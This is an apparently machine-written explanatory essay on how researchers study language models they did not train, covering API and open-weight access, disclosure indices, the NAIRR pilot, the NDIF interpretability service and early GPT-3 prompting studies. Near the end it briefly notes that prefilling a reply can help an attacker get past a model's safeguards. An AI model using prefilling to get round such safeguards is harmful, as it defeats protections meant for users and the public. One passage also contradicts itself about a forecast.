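# Using Models Others Have Trained: Whether API Access and Open Weights Preserve Research Intuition

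## How researchers came to study models they did not train

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn from enormous collections of text to predict and produce language. A few organisations, nearly all of them companies, train the most capable models. Most other researchers work with models that someone else has trained. They either send requests to a company's servers through an application programming interface (API) or download the model and run it on their own hardware.

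Until well into the 2010s, AI researchers normally built the systems they studied, trained them, watched them fail and trained them again. Researchers who now use models trained by others save a great deal of money and time. It is less clear whether they can still learn enough to predict how frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, will behave. It is also unclear what knowledge the rest of the field loses when a few organisations do all the training.

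### From raw text to an assistant

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, look inside it and alter it.

Pretraining comes first and usually costs the most. A training program feeds the model text in small pieces known as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The program then checks which token really came next and shifts the weights slightly, so that the model would have given that token a higher probability. Written out, the program tries to reduce the loss

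L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t after seeing all the earlier ones. A confident correct guess adds almost nothing to the loss, and a confident wrong one adds a lot. Leading models have gone through tens of trillions of tokens in this way, over more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index. Researchers measure the quantity of calculation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

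Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule called a reward grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

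People who train a model decide which documents to keep, how much code to mix in, how fast to update the weights, what to reward, and when to stop. They see what follows from these choices, including the bad ones, while people who receive the finished weights see only a single outcome.

### What each form of access opens up

The narrowest form of access is a chat window or an API that returns only text. The researcher controls the prompt and perhaps a few settings, and sees the reply but not how it was produced. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a commercial system may wrap the language model in hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so a correct sum does not necessarily show that the model can add. Providers also change their products. Between the March and June 2023 versions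 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so the comparison cannot be repeated. A researcher may spend months learning how a system behaves, only for it to be withdrawn the next year. Text alone is still enough to establish that some system can do a task, or to obtain a mathematical proof that people then check, and it is the right material for studying how products affect their users.

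Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to tokens. Michaelov and colleagues explain their value with the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A text API returns only the continuation the model rates most likely. To test whether the model's predictions reflect what is physically possible, a researcher would rather compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water", which are both unlikely words, though only leaves would make a pillow. Asking the model the question in words is a different test, because a model cannot read off its own output probabilities, and the question format seems to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. However, APIs that return log-probabilities mostly do so only for text that the model itself produced. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed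 model since GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) and Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) that gives the probability of a token the researcher chooses.

A training API lets researchers change the model as well as the prompt. The provider runs the hardware and keeps the weights, while the researcher supplies the data or, in some services, the training loop (the program that decides what the model sees and how its weights change). Further training on a small, chosen dataset is called fine-tuning, and researchers compare the model's behaviour before and after it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), a framework for outside scrutiny, treats fine-tuning as necessary for red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults, because prompts alone do not bring out everything a model can do. It adds that a company could also offer its base model through an API without releasing the weights. However, outsiders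 have not seen the earlier stages of a closed assistant's training, so if it reacts strangely to a little new data, they cannot trace the reaction to one of those stages.

Open weights remove several of these obstacles. The researcher's downloaded copy stays as it is and comes without hidden instructions. It gives the full probability distribution for any input and exposes the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer. The researcher can fine-tune the model, delete parts of it or overwrite an activation and observe the effect. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, gives interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside models, as its example of research that often needs weights. Large models require expensive machines, but *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a shared service that runs open-weight models remotely and lets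 researchers read and alter their internals.

Open weights usually come without a full account of how the model was made. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about their models and how they make them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests on which it reports scores. A researcher with the weights can therefore measure a high score exactly and still not know whether the model solved the problems or had been trained on them.

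Fully open models are released with their training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Michaelov and colleagues give Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples. A researcher can search the data for a sentence that the model repeats, or run the same test on successive checkpoints to find out when an ability appeared. These materials record only the choices the developers made, so they don't show how the model would have turned out under different ones.

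Only a researcher who trains a model can vary everything about it, but that model usually has to be small. In *Choose Your Weapon*, an essay of advice to academics, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) give the example of an OpenAI agent that learned to craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. That single experiment took nine days on 720 graphics processors (GPUs) and cost a few hundred thousand dollars. They add that each success follows months or years of unreported debugging, tuning and failed starts, so a laboratory needs this level of compute constantly.

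A company can also give selected outsiders deeper access than it sells, under conditions that depend on purpose and risk, which specialists call structured access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes "gray-box" access, which adds things like sampling probabilities or a model's written reasoning, from "white-box" access to weights and activations. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to training data, logs and company documents. It reports that outside evaluators often get only ordinary API access, at the developer's discretion, and seldom more than a few weeks before a launch.

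### Research intuition, and a way to test for it

Research intuition here means the ability to predict an experiment's likely result and to judge what is worth trying. It rests partly on published knowledge and partly on what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgement that people cannot fully write down and mostly acquire through practice and personal contact.

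Training models seems to require a good deal of practical know-how. Togelius and Yannakakis say that designing a reward often involves a "black art" or, more formally, practical wisdom, because researchers have to try one reward after another in long experiments until something works. Large training runs also require engineering skill. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) note in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that hardware failures during training often need manual repair by dedicated engineers, whom university groups tend not to have. They also compared leading papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and found that industry papers frequently discussed training stability, memory efficiency and dividing work among many processors, while academic papers mostly did not.

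Tacit knowledge is different from secret information, though the two are easily confused. A company that withholds its data mixture could publish it tomorrow and give outsiders that information. Even if it published every document it owns, however, other people would still have to watch loss curves to develop an engineer's sense of when one looks wrong. Outsiders currently lack both kinds of knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much each gap contributes to what they fail to foresee.

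"Intuition" is so vague a term that almost any claim about it is hard to disprove. Researchers can test their intuition by writing down a prediction, running the experiment and comparing the prediction with the result.

- What will a given model do? A researcher might guess how a particular assistant will respond if the same question arrives in a misleading form.
- What will a change in training do? For instance, what happens to a model's arithmetic if its developers leave computer code out of the pretraining data?
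- What will the next, larger model do? Here the researcher forecasts the abilities and failures of a system that does not yet exist, from those that do.

A prediction counts only if it beats an obvious guess, such as that the next model will behave like the last one. A researcher can also have one of the three abilities without the others. Someone who has spent thousands of hours at a chat window may predict one assistant's replies very well but have no idea how it would have turned out with different data. People acquire this judgement by being wrong and finding out, so the form of access determines both what researchers can measure and which kinds of mistake they can make. A text API gives them feedback on guesses about outputs, but they get no feedback on guesses about training until somebody trains a model. One 2022 proposal for academics suggested that access to finished models could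 stand in for training. Whether it can, or whether people must at least train small models themselves, may well differ for each of the three abilities.

The right comparison for outsiders is with the people who train models, who don't have perfect foresight either. Michaelov and colleagues observe that even new pretraining data from similar sources can abruptly change a model's internal state in ways nobody can anticipate.

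### How training left the universities

In 2023, Togelius and Yannakakis recalled that only ten years earlier, anyone needed only a decent desktop computer and an internet connection to compete with the best researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable machine-learning models, meaning models that were highly cited, historically important or better than anything before them. Of the quarter that used the most compute for their time, academic laboratories made about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams from industry alone made around 81% in 2022. That year, developers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters (weights). Industry alone made 16, academia alone made one, and joint teams or other kinds of organisation made the other six.

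Money explains much, but not all, of why researchers study models they did not train. A doctoral student needs first-author papers within a few years, whereas a large training run occupies many people for months and gives them a single paper to share. Some of them also do software engineering that earns no academic credit. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention a more benign cause, which is that academic research is more varied and a good part of it never needed large machines.

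Academics continued to work on large models by studying ones that others had trained. This research began with models they could download, such as BERT, a language model that Google released with open weights in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 papers studying BERT or its relatives at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2019 and 65 in 2021. Closed APIs became important somewhat later. API access is now the most common form of release, offered for 45 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of those 95, whereas as recently as 2020 roughly as many notable models came with open training code as without it.

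The latest shares are even more lopsided. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps the standard database of AI models, identified no notable model from academia in 2024. For 2025, the AI Index, which uses Epoch's data, counts 87 models from industry (91.6%), five from collaborations between industry and academia, two from other bodies and one from academia.

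These figures cover all notable models, not only the most compute-intensive quarter, so they do not continue the series that fell from 65% to 10%. The definition of "notable" also favors industry. Epoch's criteria, as listed in Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), include having more than a million monthly users or costing more than a million dollars to train, and few university projects could meet either. For this reason, Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that counted as notable only through wide use or deployment, and they still found the decline. Joint projects, which made up about a fifth of the large models after 2012, soften the decline a little, since they presumably let some academics see large training runs from the inside.

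Meanwhile, an ordinary research group still has modest equipment. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, searched 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences for mentions of hardware. Among the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count, 35.9% used one or two and only 11.7% used nine or more. These figures include papers with authors from industry.

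Chen and colleagues also have evidence for a more cheerful view. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for between 83.9% and 89.9% of reported computing capability but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. Researchers with small machines evidently still produce work that their colleagues read. But just 38.5% of the papers reported both the type and the number of their GPUs, and the measure ignores how long the machines ran, so an afternoon on eight GPUs counts the same as a month. More importantly, citations measure attention, and researchers could cite each other often while all of them got worse at predicting what the next model will do.

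### The view from inside the field

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers about what had changed in their field. The interviews lasted about an hour each and ran from November 2022 to May 2023, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released. The team chose some participants for variety in career stage, location and research area, and earlier participants recommended others. About 69% worked in academia and the rest in industry. The team labelled passages of the transcripts by theme, revised the labels in weekly meetings, and checked their findings against citations and word use in the field's main archive of papers.

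Participants described steadily losing touch with how their tools worked. One had once spent something like 90% of the time re-implementing other people's papers, work that shared software later made unnecessary. A teacher used to urge students to build methods from scratch so that they would understand every detail, but stopped because "it's just too complicated". Others blamed the pace of the field more than its complexity. New students benefited, needing only a few weeks to get started instead of six months. But there were also accidents. One group discovered an hour before a deadline that its students had used two different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, in a single experiment, and submitted the paper anyway.

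How much a researcher loses by never training a large model depends on how much training one teaches, and the participants disagreed about that. One said scaling a model up was "super simple" once the GPUs were there, while another thought people underestimated the work of training a large model. If scaling is simple, outsiders mainly lack money and miss very little tacit knowledge. The interviews cannot settle this, because they record only what established researchers, mostly at Western institutions and all with at least three publications, believed about their field. Nobody tested whether students who no longer build models from scratch predict experiments any worse than their predecessors did.

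Most participants doubted that experiments on black-box models, which outsiders can reach only through an API, were scientifically valid. One compared them to research done with Google's search engine in the early 2000s, which had drawn similar criticism. But a participant who worked on language models in industry defended the practice, saying that computer science was having its "CERN moment" and adding, "there's only one Large Hadron Collider, right?"

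The comparison with CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is worth taking seriously. The Large Hadron Collider is far too expensive for any university to copy. Thousands of physicists analyse its collisions, and although very few have tuned one of its magnets, nobody supposes they lack intuition about particles. Not having built the machine therefore does not in itself prevent researchers from developing intuition.

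Those physicists, however, know how the machine is built. CERN publishes the collider's design and beam energy, and the teams that run the detectors publish how these respond. A physicist outside the group that operates the accelerator can therefore simulate what a detector should record before the data arrive, and learn from errors in the prediction. Users of a closed model have no such specification. Gururaja and colleagues themselves note that the collider and the Hubble telescope are public endeavours, unlike most large language models. Disclosure has also declined. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, but most companies that appeared in both editions also scored lower, with OpenAI down 14 points and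 Meta down 29. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs, one of the more open firms, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

The collider analogy has another weakness, which full specifications would reduce but not remove. A collider is an instrument for observing something else, and protons behave the same way no matter who runs it. A language model is both the instrument and the object of study, and its developers created much of what researchers later find in it. When an outsider finds a striking regularity in a closed model, it may be a general fact about language models or the result of a decision someone made during post-training.

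*NNsight and NDIF* describes a remote service for open-weight models that is probably this field's closest equivalent to a particle collider. Its builders also cite the precedent of sciences that pool money for shared instruments. The service gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, and *NNsight and NDIF* can only encourage the companies that own them to offer something similar.

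## A 2022 proposal to give academics access to models, not only computing power

The idea of a shared public service for studying large models predates NDIF. By early 2022 the United States was planning a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics computing power and data, including some government data. Congress had asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) to set up a task force on its design. Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that academics would also need access to the models themselves.

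The 2022 proposal predicted that a growing share of important research would build on large pretrained models that outsiders could reach only through an API. It therefore recommended that the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) run a platform for hosted models, let researchers spend their NAIRR budget on such models even when a company hosted them, and look for ways to persuade companies, universities and government agencies to contribute.

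On the proposed platform, researchers could prompt models, fine-tune them, compare them and do interpretability research. Access would be structured, so researchers could use most models easily but would have to apply for those with a high potential for misuse. NAIRR would monitor for suspicious activity. Anderljung and colleagues expected that persuading companies to share their models would be the hardest part. NAIRR could pay them, promise strong cybersecurity, or point out that the public trusts claims about a model more when outsiders have checked them. In the meantime, it could host models that academics had made.

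### Why models rather than processors

The proposal rested partly on the cost of training. The compute used to train record-setting models had doubled roughly every six months since 2012. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher about $9.2 million, and Google's newer PaLM between $9 million and $17 million. Research on a model that was already trained cost far less. Academics also tended to lack the engineers needed to run a very large model, and an API would spare them that work.

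Companies had reasons to keep their weights to themselves, since they could not easily charge for a downloaded copy or stop people from misusing it. Anderljung and colleagues thought academics were particularly well suited to scrutinising models, because many had chosen university life to understand things and they were more likely to worry about how the profit motive affected private laboratories. There was plenty to scrutinise, because a developer might not understand how its own model worked and might not reveal what it did know.

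The points about cost, engineering and company incentives explain why academics would stop training large models. Only the point about scrutiny concerns what academics would be good at afterwards, and it is about examining existing models. Anderljung and colleagues did not ask whether people who only examine models could still predict what a different training run would produce.

### The price of a study and the price of a training run

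For about the cost of training one Gopher-sized model, Anderljung and colleagues estimated, every AI doctoral student in the United States could have enough credit for five studies of bias in a language model. They started from a real paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. Its authors, they guessed, had sent fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens and received replies of similar length. OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens for the version of GPT-3 they had in mind, so the whole study cost about

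10,000 × (20 + 20) × $0.06 / 1,000 = $24

They raised this to $100 to be safe. About 4,700 people a year completed AI doctorates at American universities, and at four years per doctorate that makes roughly 19,000 students at any one time. Five studies each come to

19,000 × 5 × $100 = $9.5 million

which is close to the estimate for Gopher. At the unrounded price of $24, the bill would be only about $2.3 million.

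The multiplication is right, but the studies are unusually small. Many newer models reason at length before they answer. If each reply ran to 10,000 tokens instead of 20, the same 10,000 prompts would cost about $6,000 at GPT-3's price. Prices have changed since, so this figure only shows how much the estimate depends on short replies. The training costs are also rough, because they leave out failed attempts before the final run and assume commercial cloud prices, when large companies probably pay less.

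A more serious problem is that the calculation includes the cost of studying finished models but not the cost of studying training. With $500 of credit, a student could check thousands of guesses about how GPT-3 would complete a sentence. Finding out directly how GPT-3 would have behaved without some of the web pages in its training data would take another full training run, which would have cost about 9,000 times as much.

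Fine-tuning narrows the gap somewhat. OpenAI charged $120 to fine-tune GPT-3 on a million tokens, so $500 would have covered about four million. OpenAI had used fewer than one million in a paper on making GPT-3's output less toxic. A student could therefore have tested some guesses about changes made to a model after pretraining, though none about pretraining itself.

The comparison is also between one Gopher and 95,000 bias studies, but a funder has options in between. For example, the same money could have paid for students to train many small models. Anderljung and colleagues did not estimate the cost of that option, although it matters most for intuition about training.

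### Whether researchers should still do everything themselves

Anderljung and colleagues partly answered this worry. They wrote that "full-stack" AI research, in which one group does everything from running the hardware to designing the experiment, was becoming inefficient. Engineers were specialising in running large models while researchers concentrated on research questions, as tends to happen when a field matures. Almost every AI researcher already relied on software libraries written by others, such as PyTorch, and their peers didn't see this as a weakness.

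Some of what academics would give up under the 2022 proposal is certainly no loss. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), the report of an NSF workshop, describes graduate students who maintain their group's computing cluster, dealing with failed machines and upgrading software. The participants thought these chores took time from research and taught the students nothing valuable. Researchers in industry who ran similar experiments did not have to do them. A hosting service that took over this work would not weaken students' intuition about models.

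Choosing training data or noticing that a run is going wrong is different work. Here the comparison with PyTorch has the same weakness as the one with CERN, since users of a closed model cannot look up how it was made. A researcher inside a company can presumably ask the engineer who ran the training why the loss jumped, but an academic with an API key has no such colleague to ask.

Many academics seem to feel this lack, because they go to some trouble to get around it. Gil and Jha report that many AI professors hold dual appointments and spend a day a week or more in industry, or take long leaves there, to use its computing power, data and proprietary models. They are often not allowed to publish what they do there, but by working there they gain a sense of what kinds of results large resources make possible, which is close to a definition of tacit knowledge. Some students gain some of it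 through internships. The workshop produced no count of such arrangements, so it is hard to say how far this knowledge spreads beyond the people who have them.

### What NAIRR has offered

The NAIRR pilot opened in January 2024 and included models, but it offered far more in computing power. In NSF's list of contributions, NVIDIA pledged $30 million, including $24 million in computing time, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits and access to models, including OpenAI's. Pledges of model access alone were much smaller. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic promised API access for ten researchers working on climate change.

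At the 2022 price, $1 million would pay for 10,000 bias studies, so the conditions may have mattered more than the amounts. Anthropic's pledge did not help a linguist who wanted to know how Claude handles ambiguous sentences. Credits for an ordinary API also give researchers less access than a platform on which outsiders could study the internals of company models.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for applicants, lists what was available in January 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Groq and SambaCloud provided model services. Microsoft's cloud was available, but those of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google were "on pause". Five publicly funded computing centres together listed about 1,360 NVIDIA H100 and Grace Hopper processors. OpenAI's Minecraft experiment had used more than half that number of GPUs, though they were older and slower. Hundreds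 of NAIRR projects have to share the centres' machines, some of which NSF also allocates through another programme.

The application process probably suits studies of finished models better than training. Applicants write up to three pages, explain in detail how they calculated the computing time they need, and hear back within three months. They must then use the allocation within a year. Dahan and colleagues report that applicants often fail to show that their team has worked at a similar scale before, which is difficult for a group that has never trained a large model. Gil and Jha had already observed that exploratory AI research fits badly with proposals that must lay out the expected results, because some experiments fail and force a rethink. By contrast, researchers who send prompts to an API can estimate the bill quite well in advance. The pilot has since added smaller start-up allocations,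 which last up to three months and take two weeks to review.

By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the number of research teams and educators at about 900. That is a lot for a pilot, but small compared with the 19,000 doctoral students in the 2022 estimate. Access to shared national machines has also been uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that universities in the top category for research activity accounted for about 71% of users and roughly three-quarters of computing time between 2014 and 2023.

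Awards do not necessarily lead to research, either. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI, including NAIRR's and six run by AI companies. Nine stated clearly who could apply, but seven reported nothing about whether recipients used what they received or what came of it. In eight or nine, the public terms did not make clear that a researcher could use the award as intended without further action by the university. The count is uncertain because two AI-assisted readings of the documents gave different totals, and they often differed on individual programmes.

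Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace for her own research team, but her university required a review even of free AI tools. She requested one, received an automatic ticket number, and had heard nothing more 18 days later. The provider could count the 25 seats as awarded while her students were still waiting for permission to use them. One unanswered request proves little about universities in general.

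The pilot's successor is a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF is giving it $35 million over five years to run a portal, support users and coordinate the suppliers of machines and models. That is $7 million a year, less than the estimated cost of training Gopher. A separate $100 million programme will support up to ten regional hubs. NSF will mainly pay for coordination and training, while states, universities, companies and charities contribute the computing resources. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that NAIRR still lacks permanent status in law, and that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give it one.

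NSF does not expect to catch up with the companies. Its acting head of computer science, Ellen Zegura, said in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* that the agency would be "priced out" of the very highest end. She wanted academics to work one level down but within "shooting distance", because otherwise there is no path from testing an idea to using it at full scale. This assumes that what researchers learn one level down still holds at the top, and that the gap between the levels does not grow too large.

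### Experiments inside a hosted model

Other publicly funded systems have come closer to the hosting platform in the 2022 proposal, but they offer only open-weight models. The National Research Platform (NRP) provides some through an API and retires older models as better ones appear. Jetstream2 (2025), a research cloud, reported that 191 people used the web page of its new model service in roughly the first three months. The service had already replaced one Llama model with a newer one, though researchers with the hardware can still run the old one themselves.

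The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which NSF also funds, lets outsiders work on a model's internals. Its builders wanted to spare researchers the trouble of running very large models themselves. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to load, spread over many processors in several machines.

An experiment on a model's internals usually consists of a few lines of code inserted between two steps of its computation. *NNsight and NDIF* gives a small example with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researcher enters the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons (single numbers among the activations) in one layer to 10. The model then produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth". This shows that these neurons influence the answer, which prompting alone could not establish.

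For a model this small, the researcher can run the code on a local machine. For a very large one, the NNsight library sends the experiment to the model:

1. The researcher downloads an outline of the model without its weights and writes the experiment in ordinary Python.
2. NNsight does not run the code yet. It records the operations, and the places where they connect to the model, in a file called an intervention graph.
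3. NDIF receives the file and runs the model, which it keeps loaded, carrying out the extra operations at the right moments. If the model is split across many processors, each one receives the whole graph and handles its own slice of the weights.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

Formally, the model's computation is a graph C with variables V and operations A. The experiment adds a small graph C′, with variables V′ and operations A′, and two sets of connections between the graphs. "Getters", G ⊆ V × A′, carry values from the model into the experiment, and "setters", S ⊆ V′ × A, carry new values back. The combined graph must have no loops, so an edit cannot depend on a value it would change.

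This format lets many people share one copy of a model, because each experiment leaves the original untouched. Anthropic had earlier built an internal tool called Garçon that lets its own researchers inspect and alter large models remotely. Garçon accepts arbitrary code, and running different users' code on the same copy is unsafe, so each user needs a separate, expensive copy. NDIF's builders say companies could technically offer outsiders similar remote access without handing over the weights.

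In tests on a family of models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, NDIF was also faster overall than a conventional research computer for models of about three billion parameters or more. The conventional computer had to load the model first, which took longer for larger models, whereas NDIF already had it loaded and added only a roughly constant network delay. NDIF's access keys are free. Its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, among the available models and says users can ask for others to be loaded, including checkpoints.

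A researcher who works this way can learn a lot about why a model does what it does. This prepares them much better than prompting does to predict what the model will do in unfamiliar situations.

### Which models researchers actually study

The builders of NDIF also checked which models interpretability researchers were studying, using 184 papers from a survey of the field. For each paper, they looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model it studied. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, on which random guessing earns 25%. Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. Much stronger open-weight models were available for part of that time, so the builders suspected that engineering and infrastructure were holding researchers back.

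That is plausible, but some researchers surely chose small models because they are easier to understand. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), much research in the area still uses small models and simplified tasks, which are useful as controlled settings but may produce findings that do not carry over to realistic ones. The paper does not count these studies, so it cannot show whether the 60.6% has gone up or down.

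*Frontier Lag* (2026) has a recent count, but it covers papers that evaluate what AI systems can do, which is a different literature. The median paper used a model 10.45 points behind the best one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. That gap is about one generation of models. The rules for including papers guaranteed some lag, so only its size is a finding. The count cannot show whether a newer model would have overturned any particular paper's conclusion.

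Still, the result suggests that access is not the whole problem. An evaluation usually needs only an API, which can offer a new model as soon as its developer releases it, yet the typical paper was a generation behind. The slow pace of research and publishing may explain much of this. A reader who learns about AI from such papers is forming expectations about models that the companies have already replaced.

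### How the forecast turned out

Anderljung and colleagues predicted that the most important models would be accessed through APIs and that companies would become increasingly reluctant to let anyone download a model. The first prediction has held up well, since API access is now the most common form of release, but the second has held up less well.

The second has not. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek released those of its reasoning model R1. NRP's selection includes Qwen, Kimi and GLM models. NDIF hosts an open-weight model from OpenAI, whose GPT-3 had been one of the post's main examples of API-only access. In a comparison by NDIF's builders, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on MMLU but scored far higher than the models used in most interpretability papers. At that time, at least, closed weights were not what kept most interpretability researchers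 from using stronger models.

Anderljung and colleagues also hoped that APIs would become more like open weights. They pointed out that OpenAI had recently added fine-tuning, and that a company could let outsiders analyse a model's inner workings without releasing the weights. Companies have since developed training APIs further, but their ordinary APIs now give less access in other ways. An article republished by the technical publisher O'Reilly lists what developers have lost. OpenAI returns no log-probabilities for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never offered them, and Google gives only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Anthropic used to let users write the opening words of Claude's reply (called prefilling), but stopped with its Claude 4.6 models. All three companies now show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text, and OpenAI asks for government identification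 before showing even those.

The companies have reasons for this. Competitors can use a stronger model's outputs to train a cheaper one to imitate it, and they learn more from each output if it comes with probabilities and reasoning. Prefilling can also help an attacker get past a model's safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues would have recognised both concerns, and they proposed giving trusted researchers more access than the public gets. Some companies now do this. In one programme in Lavinda's study, Anthropic verifies life-science organisations for specialised access. But the company decides who qualifies and for what purpose, whereas the 2022 proposal gave a public body a large part in that decision.

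The missing reasoning text makes it harder to develop intuition. Suppose a researcher predicts that a model will solve a problem and it fails. The full text might show that the model misread the question, or that it reasoned correctly until one bad step near the end. Each explanation would change the researcher's understanding of the model in a different way. A summary may obscure which one is right, so the researcher learns little about why the prediction was wrong.

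## The GPT-3 API, 2020 to 2023: what prompting taught and what it hid

OpenAI's API for GPT-3, which opened in 2020, let outsiders see more than most commercial APIs do now. It offered base models as well as assistants, with no hidden instructions or extra tools. It also returned log-probabilities, which the large companies have since restricted or dropped. Over three years, people who had never trained a large model learned a good deal about what the models could do by prompting them. They had less success working out how training had produced the behavior they saw.

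### Five extra words

In early 2022 even very large language models did badly on arithmetic problems that take several steps. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that a single added sentence helped a great deal. They used it in two steps:

1. They gave the model a question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out some reasoning.
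2. They sent back the question and the reasoning, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number that the model produced.

The method is "zero-shot" because the prompt contains no worked examples. For comparison, the team also asked each question with only the answer phrase. They tried 17 models, from 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters, but mostly used text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They repeated the main tests on Google's PaLM. MultiArith and GSM8K are sets of arithmetic word problems, and in the last-letter test the model must join the final letters of four names.

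| Test | Model | Correct without the sentence | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | text-davinci-002 | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| MultiArith | PaLM 540B | 25.5% | 66.1% |
| GSM8K | PaLM 540B | 12.5% | 43.0% |
| Last letters | text-davinci-002 | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | text-davinci-002 | 68.8% | 64.6% |

Eight worked examples with the reasoning written out did better still, scoring 93.0% on MultiArith, but someone had to write them for each kind of task. Eight examples without the reasoning scored only 33.8%.

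Some of the paper's gains are less solid than those in arithmetic. In one test, the model had to say whether a coin still showed heads after four people had each flipped it or left it alone. The score rose from 12.8% to 91.4% with an answer phrase fitted to the test, but from 53.8% to 87.8% with a plain "The answer is". Much of the first gain therefore came from a badly chosen baseline. On StrategyQA, a test of commonsense reasoning, the gain disappeared with the plain phrase.

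The team also tried sixteen phrases on MultiArith. Those that encouraged reasoning all raised the score, while misleading or irrelevant ones ("Don't think. Just feel.", "Abrakadabra!") left it about the same or lowered it. A researcher could probably have guessed that, but it would have been harder to guess that "First," would reach 77.3% and "Let's think" only 57.5%.

The sentence did little for small models and more as models grew, so anyone who had tried it only on the cheapest ones would have dismissed it. This pattern gave outsiders some basis for predicting how the next, larger model would respond. But the team that found it had some inside help, since Gu worked at Google and Google researchers helped the team run PaLM, which the public could not use at the time.

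### Base models as simulators

Other users of the API wanted a general picture of the models. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the writer janus (2022) based one on long experience of generating fiction with base models such as davinci, the largest of the original GPT-3 models.

A base model learns from text by a huge number of writers, and a prompt rarely settles which kind of writer is at work, or what has happened before the first line. On janus's account the model behaves like a simulator of all the situations in which such a text might appear. Whenever it continues the prompt, the words it happens to produce settle some of what was open. Ten continuations of one opening can be ten stories with incompatible pasts. One way to write this down is

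p(next word | prompt) = Σ p(z | prompt) · p(next word | prompt, z)

where the sum runs over every possible z, and z stands for whatever the prompt leaves undecided, such as the author, the place or the genre. This is only an idealisation, since nobody has shown that the network carries out the sum.

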